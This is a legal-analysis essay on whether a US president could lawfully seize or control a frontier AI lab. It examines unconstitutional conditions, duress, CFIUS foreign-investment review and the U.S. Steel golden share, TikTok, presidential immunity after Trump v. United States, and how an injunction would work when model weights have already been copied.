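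The Constitution protects property in a similar way. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a program dating from the 1930s that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent of it in one year, to keep prices up. The government argued that the growers had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling a crop is an ordinary use of property, and the government cannot treat permission to sell as a benefit it grants in exchange for part of the crop.

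Suppose officials used the administration's unpublished licensing framework to tell a lab that it could release its next model only if it transferred 5 percent of its shares to the government. The lab would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government could not make farmers give up part of their raisin crop without compensation as a condition of selling the rest. The government would cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let it demand a company's secret data in return for permission to sell pesticides. A frontier model that can find flaws in hospital software can be dangerous, as pesticides can, so the government might well be entitled to set safety conditions. But Monsanto's data helped officials judge whether its product was safe, and owning 5 percent of a lab would not help them judge its model. The Court has required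 a connection between the demand and the purpose of the permit when officials demand land in exchange for a building permit. A lab would ask for the same rule, although judges have applied it mainly to real estate.

Officials can also threaten to use one power to get something that another power would not give them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly told insurers that she would overlook their violations if they stopped doing business with the gun group. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional coercion, even though she had the authority to enforce insurance law. *Vullo* protects speech, so it would help a lab that officials threatened over what it had published more than a lab in a dispute over price or shares.

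A lab that wanted to escape a contract it signed under government pressure would have to rely on the law of duress, which is hard to prove. A court will undo a contract with the government if wrongful threats left the other side no reasonable alternative. Hard bargaining is not enough, and a threat to do something lawful usually isn't wrongful. If Anthropic had given in to Hegseth in February, it would have struggled to escape the new contract, because he could lawfully stop buying Claude and had at least an arguable claim under the Defense Production Act.

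The steel case also limits what a president may obtain by threatening seizure. If he told a lab to sell the government a majority of its votes or he would sign Order A the next morning, the threat would be wrongful because he has no power to sign Order A. A sale made to avoid the order would be open to challenge.

A fair test of consent is what the company would lose by refusing. If it would lose only future sales to the government, its agreement is real, however unwelcome the terms. If it would lose private customers, money the government already owes it or permission to carry on its ordinary business, its agreement looks much more like compulsion. Intel is a difficult case under this test. Its grants depended on construction milestones, so the government did not owe it the money unconditionally. But two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu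 Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Trump dropped the demand after the two men met and the company gave up the shares.

### Would a company ever sue?

A court can apply these rules only if someone brings a case. Anthropic did, but it had already lost the relationship with the government that might have discouraged it from suing. Other companies have not always sued. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large law firms, restricting their access to federal buildings and threatening their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts, while nine others made deals with him, promising roughly $940 million of free legal work. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that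 a statute forbids fees for such licenses, but neither company sued.

A lab has more reasons than a law firm to avoid a fight with the government. It may need export licenses for its data centers abroad, approval to release its models, and electricity from projects that require federal permits. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company filed one. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon after the September ruling.

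Shareholders can't easily sue in the company's place. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and required nearly 80 percent of its stock in return. Starr International, a shareholder led by a former AIG chief executive, sued. In 2015 a trial judge held that the law on emergency lending did not let the Federal Reserve take the stock, and he rejected the defense that AIG had agreed to the deal. He awarded no damages, because without the loan the shares would have been worthless. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling on the stock, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already decided not to pursue it.

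The AIG case suggests that a stake taken without authority could survive simply because the board wants to avoid a conflict with the government. It also suggests that a lab could wait for a new president before suing, since a company generally has six years to sue the United States for money that officials took illegally. But waiting would weaken a claim of duress, because courts expect the injured side to object promptly. Money would also be an incomplete remedy if the lab had agreed, under the same pressure, to hand over its model weights.

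## Can foreign-investment review give the president control of an AI developer?

The government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, although it never bought any of the company. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company take over U.S. Steel. The law it used applies only when a foreign buyer or investor is involved. A president who wanted influence over a frontier lab with foreign shareholders might try the same law.

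### How the review works

Foreign-investment review is governed by section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565). In *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, Abdelhady traces the law to 1987, when the Japanese company Fujitsu gave up a plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker with a French owner. Opponents of the deal complained that the government had no legal power to stop a foreigner from investing, and Congress provided that power in 1988. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 721, unlike Title I, never expires.

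The president acts through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the attorney general and the secretaries of defense, commerce and state. CFIUS may review only a "covered transaction," which the statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 50*, defines in several ways. Two of them matter most for an AI lab:

- a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business, meaning the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses it;
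- a smaller investment in a business that works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, if the investor gets nonpublic technical information, a board seat or observer, or a say in certain decisions beyond voting its shares.

A frontier lab probably counts as the second kind of business. Whether its models are critical technologies depends largely on export-control lists, which the executive branch can change. But millions of people discuss their health and finances with these models, so a lab that stores the conversations very likely holds sensitive personal data.

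A full review has four stages:

1. The parties notify CFIUS of the deal, or CFIUS opens a review itself. It has 45 days to assess the effect on national security, and it can suspend a pending deal in the meantime.
2. If a risk remains, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
3. CFIUS clears the deal, negotiates or imposes conditions to reduce the risk (known as mitigation), or refers the deal to the president.
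4. The president announces his decision within 15 days.

If every stage runs to its limit, the process takes 120 days. A notice that CFIUS accepted on 1 March would lead to a presidential decision by 28 June.

The president may suspend or prohibit a covered transaction for as long as he considers appropriate. If the deal has already closed, he can direct the attorney general to ask a court to make the foreign owner sell. He must first find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security. He must also find that laws other than section 721 and IEEPA do not give him adequate authority to deal with the threat.

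### What a court can still examine

A president who blocks a deal under section 721 acts in Jackson's first category, because Congress expressly gave him the power. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026) makes the same point about conditions CFIUS attaches to a deal, quoting Jackson's statement that presidential authority is "at its maximum" when Congress has authorized the action.

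That advantage covers only what Congress authorized. Section 721 lets the president stop or undo an investment, but not put an official in charge of the American company. A president who tried would be exceeding a limited grant of power, as John Adams's administration did in *Little v. Barreme*.

Congress also barred courts from reviewing the president's two findings and his action to suspend or prohibit a deal. The D.C. Circuit considered how far that bar extends after Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small wind-farm companies in Oregon in 2012. The sites were near a navy training range, and Ralls had not notified CFIUS before completing the purchase. CFIUS stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

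In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Obama had deprived Ralls of property without due process, because the company should have received the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond. Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that the bar on judicial review did not prevent this challenge, because Ralls was contesting how Obama had reached his decision. The court required clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to keep constitutional claims out of court, and it found none.

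Even after the ruling, the government could have shown Ralls the evidence, heard its reply and made the same finding again, and no court could have reversed it. The two sides settled in 2015. The trial judge had also dismissed a claim that Obama's order exceeded section 721, because she thought the bar on judicial review covered it, and Ralls did not appeal that dismissal.

A company has two other routes to court. It can challenge the terms of an agreement with CFIUS, because the bar on judicial review protects the president's actions but does not mention such agreements. According to the Harvard Law Review, these challenges will probably fail because the executive branch defines the security concern that the terms must address. A company could also argue that an order violates a constitutional right other than due process, such as free speech, though whether *Ralls* allows this is unsettled,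 according to the article. Since 2018 all these cases have gone to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld one of the two supply-chain designations of Anthropic.

### TikTok: a presidential order, then an act of Congress

In August 2020 Trump used section 721 to order the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. The covered transaction was ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app that it later merged into TikTok. ByteDance had not submitted the purchase to CFIUS at the time.

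TikTok and ByteDance argued in the D.C. Circuit that Trump was using an old deal for one app to force the sale of a much larger business, which ByteDance had built with its own technology. They also claimed that his order took their property without compensation. The court never decided either claim, because the Biden administration had the case paused in 2021 and the government never enforced the order. Trump also tried to ban the app under IEEPA in a separate order, which trial courts blocked.

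A different law led to the eventual sale. In April 2024 Congress passed an act that named TikTok and ByteDance and prohibited app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Trump postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a group of mostly American investors took over the business, leaving ByteDance with just under 20 percent.

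A president could not easily use the 2024 act against an AI lab. It lets him designate other apps, but only if someone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls the company, for example by owning at least 20 percent of it. None of the leading American labs fits that description.

The 2020 order is the more useful precedent for a president because it used a small purchase to reach a much bigger business. But ByteDance owned all of TikTok, so the foreign owner and the business the government feared were effectively the same. An American lab would be separate from its foreign shareholders, and an order against one of them would leave the lab with its American owners.

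### The golden share in U.S. Steel

U.S. Steel was one of the companies whose mills Truman seized in 1952. In December 2023 Nippon Steel offered to buy it. CFIUS found that the deal threatened national security, but its members could not agree on conditions for approving it, so the committee referred the decision to President Biden. He blocked the deal in January 2025, though he left his successors free to reconsider. Trump ordered a new review that April and approved the takeover in June.

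Under the agreement with CFIUS, Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel and to stay out of its trade cases. U.S. Steel must remain an American corporation, keep its capacity to make steel in the United States, and have American citizens on its board and in key management positions. The agreement is confidential, but Nippon Steel disclosed its main terms.

The government also received the golden share, which pays no dividends and has no end date. It lets the government appoint one independent director and veto:

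- cuts to the $11 billion investment;
- a move of the headquarters;
- transfers of jobs to other countries;
- purchases of competing businesses;
- the closing or idling of existing plants.

The administration used the last of these vetoes within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked. The administration objected, and the company kept the plant open. The president had used a veto to keep one plant running at the owner's expense, 73 years after Truman failed to keep steel mills running by executive order.

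The golden share's legal basis is the part of section 721 that lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" with a party to a covered transaction. The Harvard Law Review concluded that the arrangement "stands on solid legal ground." It found no sign that the terms violated U.S. Steel's constitutional rights or that the Trump administration had denied the companies a fair process, and noted that many of the terms had appeared in earlier CFIUS agreements.

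The article also supports the arrangement as policy, because an ordinary agreement sets fixed rules, while a golden share lets a company later persuade officials not to use a veto. Among the critics the article cites, Stephen Heifetz of the Council on Foreign Relations called the share an unprecedented use of government power, and the columnist Andy Kessler saw it as a step toward fascism. Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council thinks the government would have only weak means of enforcing its rights.

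The legal conclusion seems somewhat too confident. Section 721 allows mitigation only of a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction." An American-owned U.S. Steel could have closed Granite City whenever it liked, and it had argued that it needed Nippon Steel's money to keep plants open. The government can reply that a Japanese owner with mills abroad has an extra reason to shut American ones. That is a fair answer for plant closures and transfers of jobs, but it is harder to see how a veto over buying competitors addresses a risk created by Japanese ownership.

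Nobody has tested this objection, probably because the companies had what they wanted. The article stresses that a golden share requires the company's consent, but U.S. Steel's shareholders would have lost a 40 percent premium if the deal had failed. Because Congress gave the president the power to block the deal, a court would be much less likely to find that pressure unlawful than to find a threat to sign Order A unlawful.

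### Foreign investors in the labs

Anthropic has foreign investors, including several state funds. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round with the American firm Coatue in February 2026 (GIC 2026) and co-led the next round in May. According to GIC's announcement, investors in the May round included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company; Singapore's state-owned Temasek; and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, criticized the company for warning about authoritarian AI while Abu Dhabi owned part of it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's stock offering in November.

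None of these investors controls Anthropic, because its founders and its trust hold the decisive votes. The company's shares for strategic business partners have no vote, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The two largest outside holders are American companies, Amazon with 14.6 percent and Google with 13.4 percent when trading began, all of it non-voting, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

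SoftBank held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board. Qatar's sovereign fund and MGX invested in xAI before it became part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has many foreign shareholders, but its two founders hold a majority of the votes.

To use section 721 against one of these stakes, a president would therefore need to show that it came with a right such as appointing a board observer or getting access to technical information. Investors usually obtain such rights through private agreements, so public shareholding figures do not show whether a stake is covered. A supplier such as SK hynix might learn a lot about a lab's future chips by working with the lab, but CFIUS would need to connect that access to the investment. Someone abroad who only buys Anthropic's listed shares gets one vote per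 share and none of these rights. Section 721 is narrower in this respect than IEEPA, which covers "any interest" of a foreigner in property.

### Can the president reopen an old deal?

CFIUS can review a completed investment that nobody submitted to it, and section 721 sets no deadline. The TikTok review, for example, began about two years after the Musical.ly purchase. CFIUS also has a process for finding unsubmitted deals. The rules on smaller investments do not apply to those completed before the 2018 expansion of the law took effect, but the largest foreign investments in American labs are more recent.

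Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government may reopen it only if a party gave CFIUS false information, left out something material, or seriously broke a mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell which of a lab's funding rounds it has cleared.

Reopening a deal would mainly hurt the investor. If Trump ordered GIC to sell its shares, Anthropic would have a new shareholder and otherwise carry on as before. Some targets would also be awkward for the administration. MGX was one of the three lead investors in the American takeover of TikTok, which Trump approved. If he ordered MGX to sell its Anthropic shares, officials would have to explain to the public and to MGX, though not necessarily to a judge, why it was a safe owner for TikTok but a danger at Anthropic.

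Officials could still pressure a lab by threatening to have CFIUS reopen all its foreign investments unless it dropped its limits on military use. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments needs investors, and new ones would hesitate if earlier ones were being forced out. The lab could claim retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic did successfully in California. But it would have to bring that claim in the D.C. Circuit, where it is unclear whether *Ralls* lets judges hear it. This threat may be the most effective way to use section 721 against a lab, but it would not give the president control of the lab.

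### A sovereign fund buys 3 percent

Suppose a Gulf state's sovereign fund agrees to pay $45 billion for a nonvoting 3 percent stake in a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it listed. The fund may send an observer to board meetings, and the lab will brief the fund's engineers every quarter on unreleased models.

The fund does not control the lab, but either the observer or the briefings would make the deal a covered transaction, regardless of the size of the stake. A separate rule requires some investors backed by foreign governments to file a short declaration before closing, but it exempts voting interests below 10 percent. If no other filing rule applied, the parties could lawfully close without telling CFIUS, and the government could still open a review years later.

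If CFIUS did review the deal, it would have good reason to worry that the fund's engineers might pass what they learned to their own government or to China. It could require the parties to:

- cancel the observer and the briefings;
- keep the fund's staff away from model weights, training code and users' conversations;
- report every request the fund makes for technical information;
- pay an independent monitor to check compliance;
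- seek approval before the fund buys more shares or acquires new rights.

Some of these conditions would affect how the lab operates. For example, CFIUS might require stronger security around the weights, and the lab would have to apply it to everyone who works with them. That would be lawful if the purpose was to keep the fund out.

CFIUS could not use the deal to make the lab accept "all lawful uses" of its models by the military, give the Pentagon a copy of the weights or let officials decide when to release new models. A useful test is whether the government's concern would disappear if the fund sold its shares. A sale would remove the danger of leaked briefings but would not settle a disagreement with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, so that disagreement does not arise from the transaction. Anthropic's terms already contained the restrictions on military use before GIC took part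 in its $13 billion funding round of 2025.

The government could reasonably respond that a foreign investor might press a lab to stop selling to the military. CFIUS may consider whether American industry can meet the needs of national defense, so it could require the lab to keep supplying the Pentagon regardless of what the investor wanted. That would preserve the lab's existing terms of sale. Requiring the lab to offer better terms would give the government something it lacked before the investment, and the lab could argue that section 721 does not allow this.

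The same objection would apply more strongly to a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel. A veto over moving the weights abroad would be clearly connected to a Gulf investor, but a veto over research plans, prices or the choice of chief executive would not be.

The lab's best protection is that it can abandon the deal. If CFIUS demanded a veto over model releases in return for approving a $45 billion investment, the lab could decline the money and look for an American investor. Once the parties abandoned the deal, CFIUS could set only the conditions needed to carry out the abandonment and address risks the deal had already created. Anthropic could probably have managed without the fund's money, because its stock offering was set to raise $81.3 billion. A lab would be in a much weaker position if it were running out of cash or if its owners wanted to sell the whole company to a foreign buyer,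 as U.S. Steel's did.

### Labs with no foreign deal

Section 721 gives the president no power over a lab that has no covered transaction. Foreign customers, employees and suppliers do not create one, because they are not investing in the lab. An attempt by Chinese hackers to steal the lab's weights does not create one either, however serious the threat. Section 721 therefore would not support Order A, in which the president objects to private American control of the models and does not identify any foreign investor.

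A president could try to get around this by declaring a minor foreign investment in the lab dangerous. Courts could not review that finding, so he might succeed in undoing the investment. But section 721 would then give him no further power over the lab, which would be entirely American-owned.

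## What would happen to a president who seized a company unlawfully?

None of the statutes a president might cite supports Order A, but he could sign it anyway. Whether the seizure was valid, whether a court could stop it, and whether anyone would face punishment for it are separate questions. In 1952 the courts found Truman's order invalid and stopped it, but nobody faced punishment. In 2024 the Supreme Court made it much harder to prosecute a president, but it left intact the courts' power to stop the officials who work for him.

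### Suing the secretary

The steel companies sued Sawyer, not Truman. Courts are very reluctant to issue an injunction against a president. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court refused to bar Andrew Johnson from enforcing the laws under which the army governed the defeated South. But a president needs other people to occupy a company's offices or copy its files, and judges can issue injunctions against those people.

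In *All The President's Men*, Morrison (2025) points out that every justice in 1952 treated the case as one about the president's power, even though Sawyer was the defendant. Immunity did not protect Sawyer, because an injunction orders an official to stop doing something he has no authority to do, rather than making him pay damages or sending him to prison. Truman's lawyers lost in the trial court after arguing that only elections and impeachment limit a president's power.

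A lab could sue the cabinet secretary named in Order A in the same way. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* generally limits an injunction to the parties who sued, so it would protect that lab but not a rival named in the next order.

If the secretary ignored an injunction, the judge could hold him in contempt. A president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Most lawyers think a president cannot pardon civil contempt, in which a judge fines or jails someone until they obey. The judge would still depend on the US marshals, who work for the Justice Department, to make an arrest.

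### What the Court decided in 2024

In August 2023, a federal grand jury indicted Trump, by then out of office, on four counts of conspiracy and obstruction for trying to overturn the 2020 election. On 1 July 2024, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. United States* that a former president has at least some immunity from prosecution for what he did in office. Roberts, writing for the majority, divided a president's acts into three groups.

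| Type of act | Protection from prosecution | How the Court applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Core constitutional powers | Absolute | Pardons, recognition of foreign governments, removal of senior officials, and Trump's discussions with the Justice Department |
| Other official acts | At least presumptive | Trump's pressure on the vice president over the electoral count |
| Unofficial acts | None | The Court did not place any of the charged conduct here |

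To overcome the presumption of immunity for an official act, a prosecutor must show that applying the criminal law to it would pose no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch. The Court left open whether this immunity should be absolute as well. Roberts reasoned that a president who feared prison would hesitate to act boldly, and that without immunity each new administration might prosecute the last one.

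The majority also limited the evidence that prosecutors can use. Prosecutors may point to the public record to show that a president performed an official act, but they may not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers to examine an act for which he is immune. In a case about Order A, a jury could see the published order but probably not a memo in which the president's lawyers had warned him that the order was illegal.

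Barrett joined most of the opinion but not the part on evidence. She thought a jury in a bribery case, for example, needs to hear about the official favor as well as the payment. She also favored narrower protection. Outside the core powers, she would let a prosecution proceed if the criminal statute covers the president's conduct and applying it would not intrude on his constitutional authority.

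Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, found no basis for the immunity in the Constitution's text or history. She noted that the framers gave members of Congress express immunity for their speeches but gave presidents none. Jackson added that officials did not need an exemption from criminal law because they could already raise defenses suited to their circumstances.

### How Roberts used the steel case

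Roberts cited the steel case repeatedly. He used it as an example of a president exceeding his authority, and wrote that courts may say when a president has done so. He borrowed Robert Jackson's phrase "conclusive and preclusive" to describe powers that belong to the president alone. Roberts reasoned that because Congress cannot regulate those powers, it cannot make their use a crime.

Jackson had used the phrase as a warning, writing that a claim to such power "must be scrutinized with caution" because it threatened the balance of the constitutional system. Vladeck, in *91. The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling*, observed that Roberts cited the surrounding discussion but none of Jackson's cautions. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) goes further, arguing that Roberts inverted Jackson's reasoning. Jackson had also worried that a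 president's unmatched access to the public weakens those meant to check him, whereas Roberts treated that access as a reason to protect what a president says.

The criticism is less persuasive against the narrowest part of the ruling. If Congress cannot limit pardons, it is hard to see how it could imprison a president merely for granting one, and even Sotomayor saw some appeal in that. But Jackson's opinion gives little support for immunity where the president and Congress share power, because he thought Congress could legislate there.

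### Would Order A count as an official act?

A prosecutor would argue that Order A was unofficial because the president had no power to issue it. The test is whether an act was "manifestly or palpably beyond" his authority, and the prosecutor would say this one was, because the steel decision has been famous for more than 70 years. Barrett reasoned similarly about the slates of false electors in the Trump indictment. She wrote that a president has no authority over how states appoint electors, and therefore no official capacity in which to influence them.

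The president would probably win the argument that the seizure order was an official act. Presidents ordinarily direct cabinet secretaries through signed orders, and the majority in Trump v. United States held that an act does not become unofficial merely because it allegedly violates a general law. Courts also may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. If an order became unofficial whenever a court struck it down, Biden would have risked prosecution over student loans and Trump over tariffs.

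The prosecutor would do better to accept that Order A was official and try to overcome the presumption of immunity. Punishing a president for using a power he lacks should not intrude on his lawful powers. Barrett applied that reasoning to Trump's request that the speaker of Arizona's House hold a hearing on election fraud. But the majority did not adopt it, and Sotomayor doubted that any prosecution could satisfy the majority's test.

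### Could the president move the seizure into the core?

A president might try to gain absolute immunity by choosing who carries out the seizure. If he told the attorney general to open a criminal investigation of the lab and have FBI agents take its servers, he would be absolutely immune from prosecution for those discussions. The Court applied that rule even to allegations that the investigations Trump wanted were shams. The lab could still challenge the search warrant and ask a judge to return its property.

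A president who used soldiers to seize the company would have a weaker claim to immunity. The majority in Trump v. United States listed command of the armed forces among the president's duties but not among its examples of exclusive powers, and the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the military. Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered commandos to assassinate a rival would be immune. Roberts dismissed the dissenters' extreme examples as fearmongering but didn't explain how a court should treat the assassination example.

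The seizure itself could not fall within the president's core powers unless the Court abandoned Youngstown, because he cannot have exclusive authority to do something he has no authority to do. He could still be absolutely immune for a related act, such as firing a commerce secretary who refused to sign the papers.

### Which crimes could a prosecutor charge?

No federal law makes it a crime, in so many words, for a president to seize a company. A prosecutor would have to adapt a more general law:

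- **Deprivation of rights.** Under 18 U.S.C. 242, an official commits a crime if he willfully deprives someone of constitutional rights. Prosecutors mainly use it against violent police officers and jailers, and they would have to prove that the president knew he was violating the lab's rights or acted in open disregard of them.
- **Theft of trade secrets.** A federal law of 1996 exempts "otherwise lawful" government activity. An unlawful seizure would not qualify, so the law could arguably apply to copying model weights. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the president meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew the owner would be harmed.
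- **Unauthorized spending.** The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for federal officials to knowingly and willfully spend money that Congress has not appropriated. This could become relevant once officials started paying a lab's computing bills from public funds, but the government has apparently never convicted anyone under it.

Officials accused of taking property can usually claim public authority as a defense. A police officer who seizes a stolen car, for example, does not commit theft. An invalid order gives no actual authority, but a president who believed his lawyers when they told him the order was valid could argue that he had no criminal intent.

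Timing would also help him. The Justice Department holds that nobody may prosecute a sitting president, and most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period. If a president signed Order A a month after taking office and served one full term, his successor's prosecutors would have about 13 months to bring charges. If he served two terms, the period would run out while he was still in office, unless a court paused it.

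### Damages and the officials who obeyed

The company could not recover damages from the president. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), an Air Force analyst named Ernest Fitzgerald claimed he had lost his job for telling Congress about the rising cost of a transport plane. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a former president is absolutely immune from damages for acts within the "outer perimeter" of his duties. Fitzgerald argued that his dismissal had broken federal statutes and so fell outside that perimeter, but the Court rejected that argument. It left open whether Congress could expressly allow such lawsuits.

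Presidential aides and cabinet secretaries have weaker protection than the president. In a companion case, the Court gave them only qualified immunity, which they lose if they violate a right that was clearly established at the time. After the steel decision, a secretary who carried out Order A would have trouble claiming that the lab's rights were unclear. In *Little v. Barreme*, Captain Little had to pay damages even though he had followed the president's instructions, although Congress later reimbursed him.

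But a lab would find it much harder to sue an individual official today. A 1988 statute generally makes the government the defendant in place of an employee who commits an ordinary civil wrong on the job. The Supreme Court has also become very unwilling to allow damages suits against federal officials for violating the Constitution, as it showed in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). The lab would probably have to seek compensation from the government, which might argue that it owes nothing for a taking that Congress never authorized.

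Subordinates also face a greater risk of prosecution than the president, although scholars disagree about how much greater. Zachary Price and Jack Goldsmith have argued that the 2024 decision does not protect them, so a president who wants something illegal done must still find people willing to risk prison. Morrison disagrees where the president's power is exclusive. He argues that if Congress cannot make it a crime for the president to use such a power, it cannot punish the officials who use it for him. He worries that the majority's broad language about executing the laws could extend this protection well beyond the Justice Department.

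Even if Morrison is right, a secretary who carried out Order A should not benefit, because seizing companies is not an exclusive presidential power. Barrett also wrote that she did not read the majority opinion as making all execution of the law a core power. The secretary's best protection would be a written Justice Department opinion that the order was lawful. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on the department's advice about harsh methods.

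### Pardons and impeachment

The president could remove most of the remaining criminal risk by pardoning everyone who took part. He could do this before anyone was charged, as Gerald Ford did for Nixon in 1974. A pardon cannot cover future crimes, so he would have to sign it after the seizure, and he might sign another on his last day in office to cover anything done since. Trump v. United States (2024) treats pardoning as a core presidential power, so prosecutors could not charge him for granting the pardons.

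A pardon covers only federal offenses, so California could still try to prosecute officials who took property from a lab in San Francisco. But federal officers are immune from state charges when federal law authorized their actions and they did only what was necessary and proper. An official who had relied on Order A would have trouble showing that federal law authorized the seizure. Nobody knows whether a president can pardon himself. The Justice Department concluded in 1974 that he cannot, and no president has tried.

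Impeachment does not depend on any of these rules. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority for abusing his power, even if he has committed no crime. The Senate can then remove him by a two-thirds vote and bar him from future office by a separate vote. He cannot prevent this with a pardon. The 2024 limits on evidence concern criminal trials, so they should not stop senators from considering his advisers' testimony. He could still claim executive privilege, however.

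The two-thirds requirement makes removal unlikely. Some Republicans introduced resolutions to impeach Truman over the steel mills, but the House never impeached him. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than necessary. Trump's lawyers told the Senate during that trial that a former president "is like any other citizen" and can face trial in court. They later argued that prosecutors could not charge him for official acts unless the Senate had convicted him first. The Supreme Court rejected that argument but gave him broad immunity on other grounds.

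### Does immunity give a president more power?

One view is that the 2024 decision enlarged the presidency. The majority wrote that courts "cannot examine" a president's use of his exclusive powers, and it did not limit that statement to criminal trials. According to Morrison, the second Trump administration quickly used the decision in civil cases. In February 2025, for example, the administration defended an order on medical care for transgender minors by arguing that courts may not supervise a president's policy directions to his subordinates.

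The decision may also change how presidents behave. Early in his presidency, Franklin Roosevelt wanted to build an airport for Washington with federal money meant for other purposes, and he asked Robert Jackson whether he was likely to go to jail for it. Jackson offered to go with him. The exchange was partly a joke, but a president who signed Order A today would have less reason to worry about being prosecuted.

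The other view is that immunity affects only prosecution. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* argues that Chief Justice Roberts could not have meant to stop courts from blocking unlawful orders, because he repeated Justice Black's rule that presidential power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. On the administration's reading, Truman could have kept the steel mills by calling the seizure a policy direction to Commerce Secretary Sawyer.

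Court rulings since then better support the second view. In 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs, and Judge Lin set aside one of the designations against Anthropic. The president's immunity from prosecution did not prevent either ruling. Immunity does not expand his legal authority, though it makes exceeding that authority less risky for him.

Courts have done little to define the immunity. Prosecutors removed the allegations about the Justice Department from the election indictment, but they dropped the case after Trump won in November 2024, before the trial judge had decided which of Trump's other acts were official. In a civil suit over the Capitol attack, an appeals court had already ruled that a president campaigning for reelection is not acting officially. Judge Amit Mehta later rejected key parts of Trump's immunity defense in that suit.

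The limits on evidence may matter in New York, where a jury convicted Trump in May 2024 of falsifying business records to hide a payment to an adult film performer. On 23 November 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a prompt new ruling on whether to move the case to federal court, as Sisak (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing hush money conviction*. If the case moves, Trump could argue in federal court that immunity requires throwing out the verdict.

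### Returning the building but not the weights

The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days, and an injunction gave them most of what they wanted. An AI lab could win the same kind of injunction and still lose control of its most valuable property, because officials could already have copied the weights of its newest model. If those weights take up two terabytes, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes.

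A judge could order the government to delete every copy, but it would be hard to confirm that officials had obeyed. Some copies might be on classified networks that the lab's lawyers could not inspect, or held by a contractor that competes with the lab. The judge could appoint an expert with a security clearance to search for them, but failing to find a copy would not prove that none remained.

If officials had used the model to train another one, the judge could order them to delete that model too. The Federal Trade Commission has required something similar of private companies. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms the company had developed with users' pictures. But engineers would still know what they had learned from the lab's code.

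The loss would depend on what the officials took. The Pentagon already has copies of some Claude models, which will lose value as better ones appear. An unreleased model would be a much greater loss, especially if a foreign government stole it from a federal network while the case continued.

The lab would therefore need a court order within hours. It could ask for a temporary restraining order barring officials from copying or moving the weights, which a judge could grant before deciding who should run the company. The Supreme Court did something similar in May 1952 when it temporarily froze steel wages. A judge could let officials stay in the lab's offices for a few weeks but require that the weights remain on the lab's own machines and that the lab or the officials record everyone who gained access to them.
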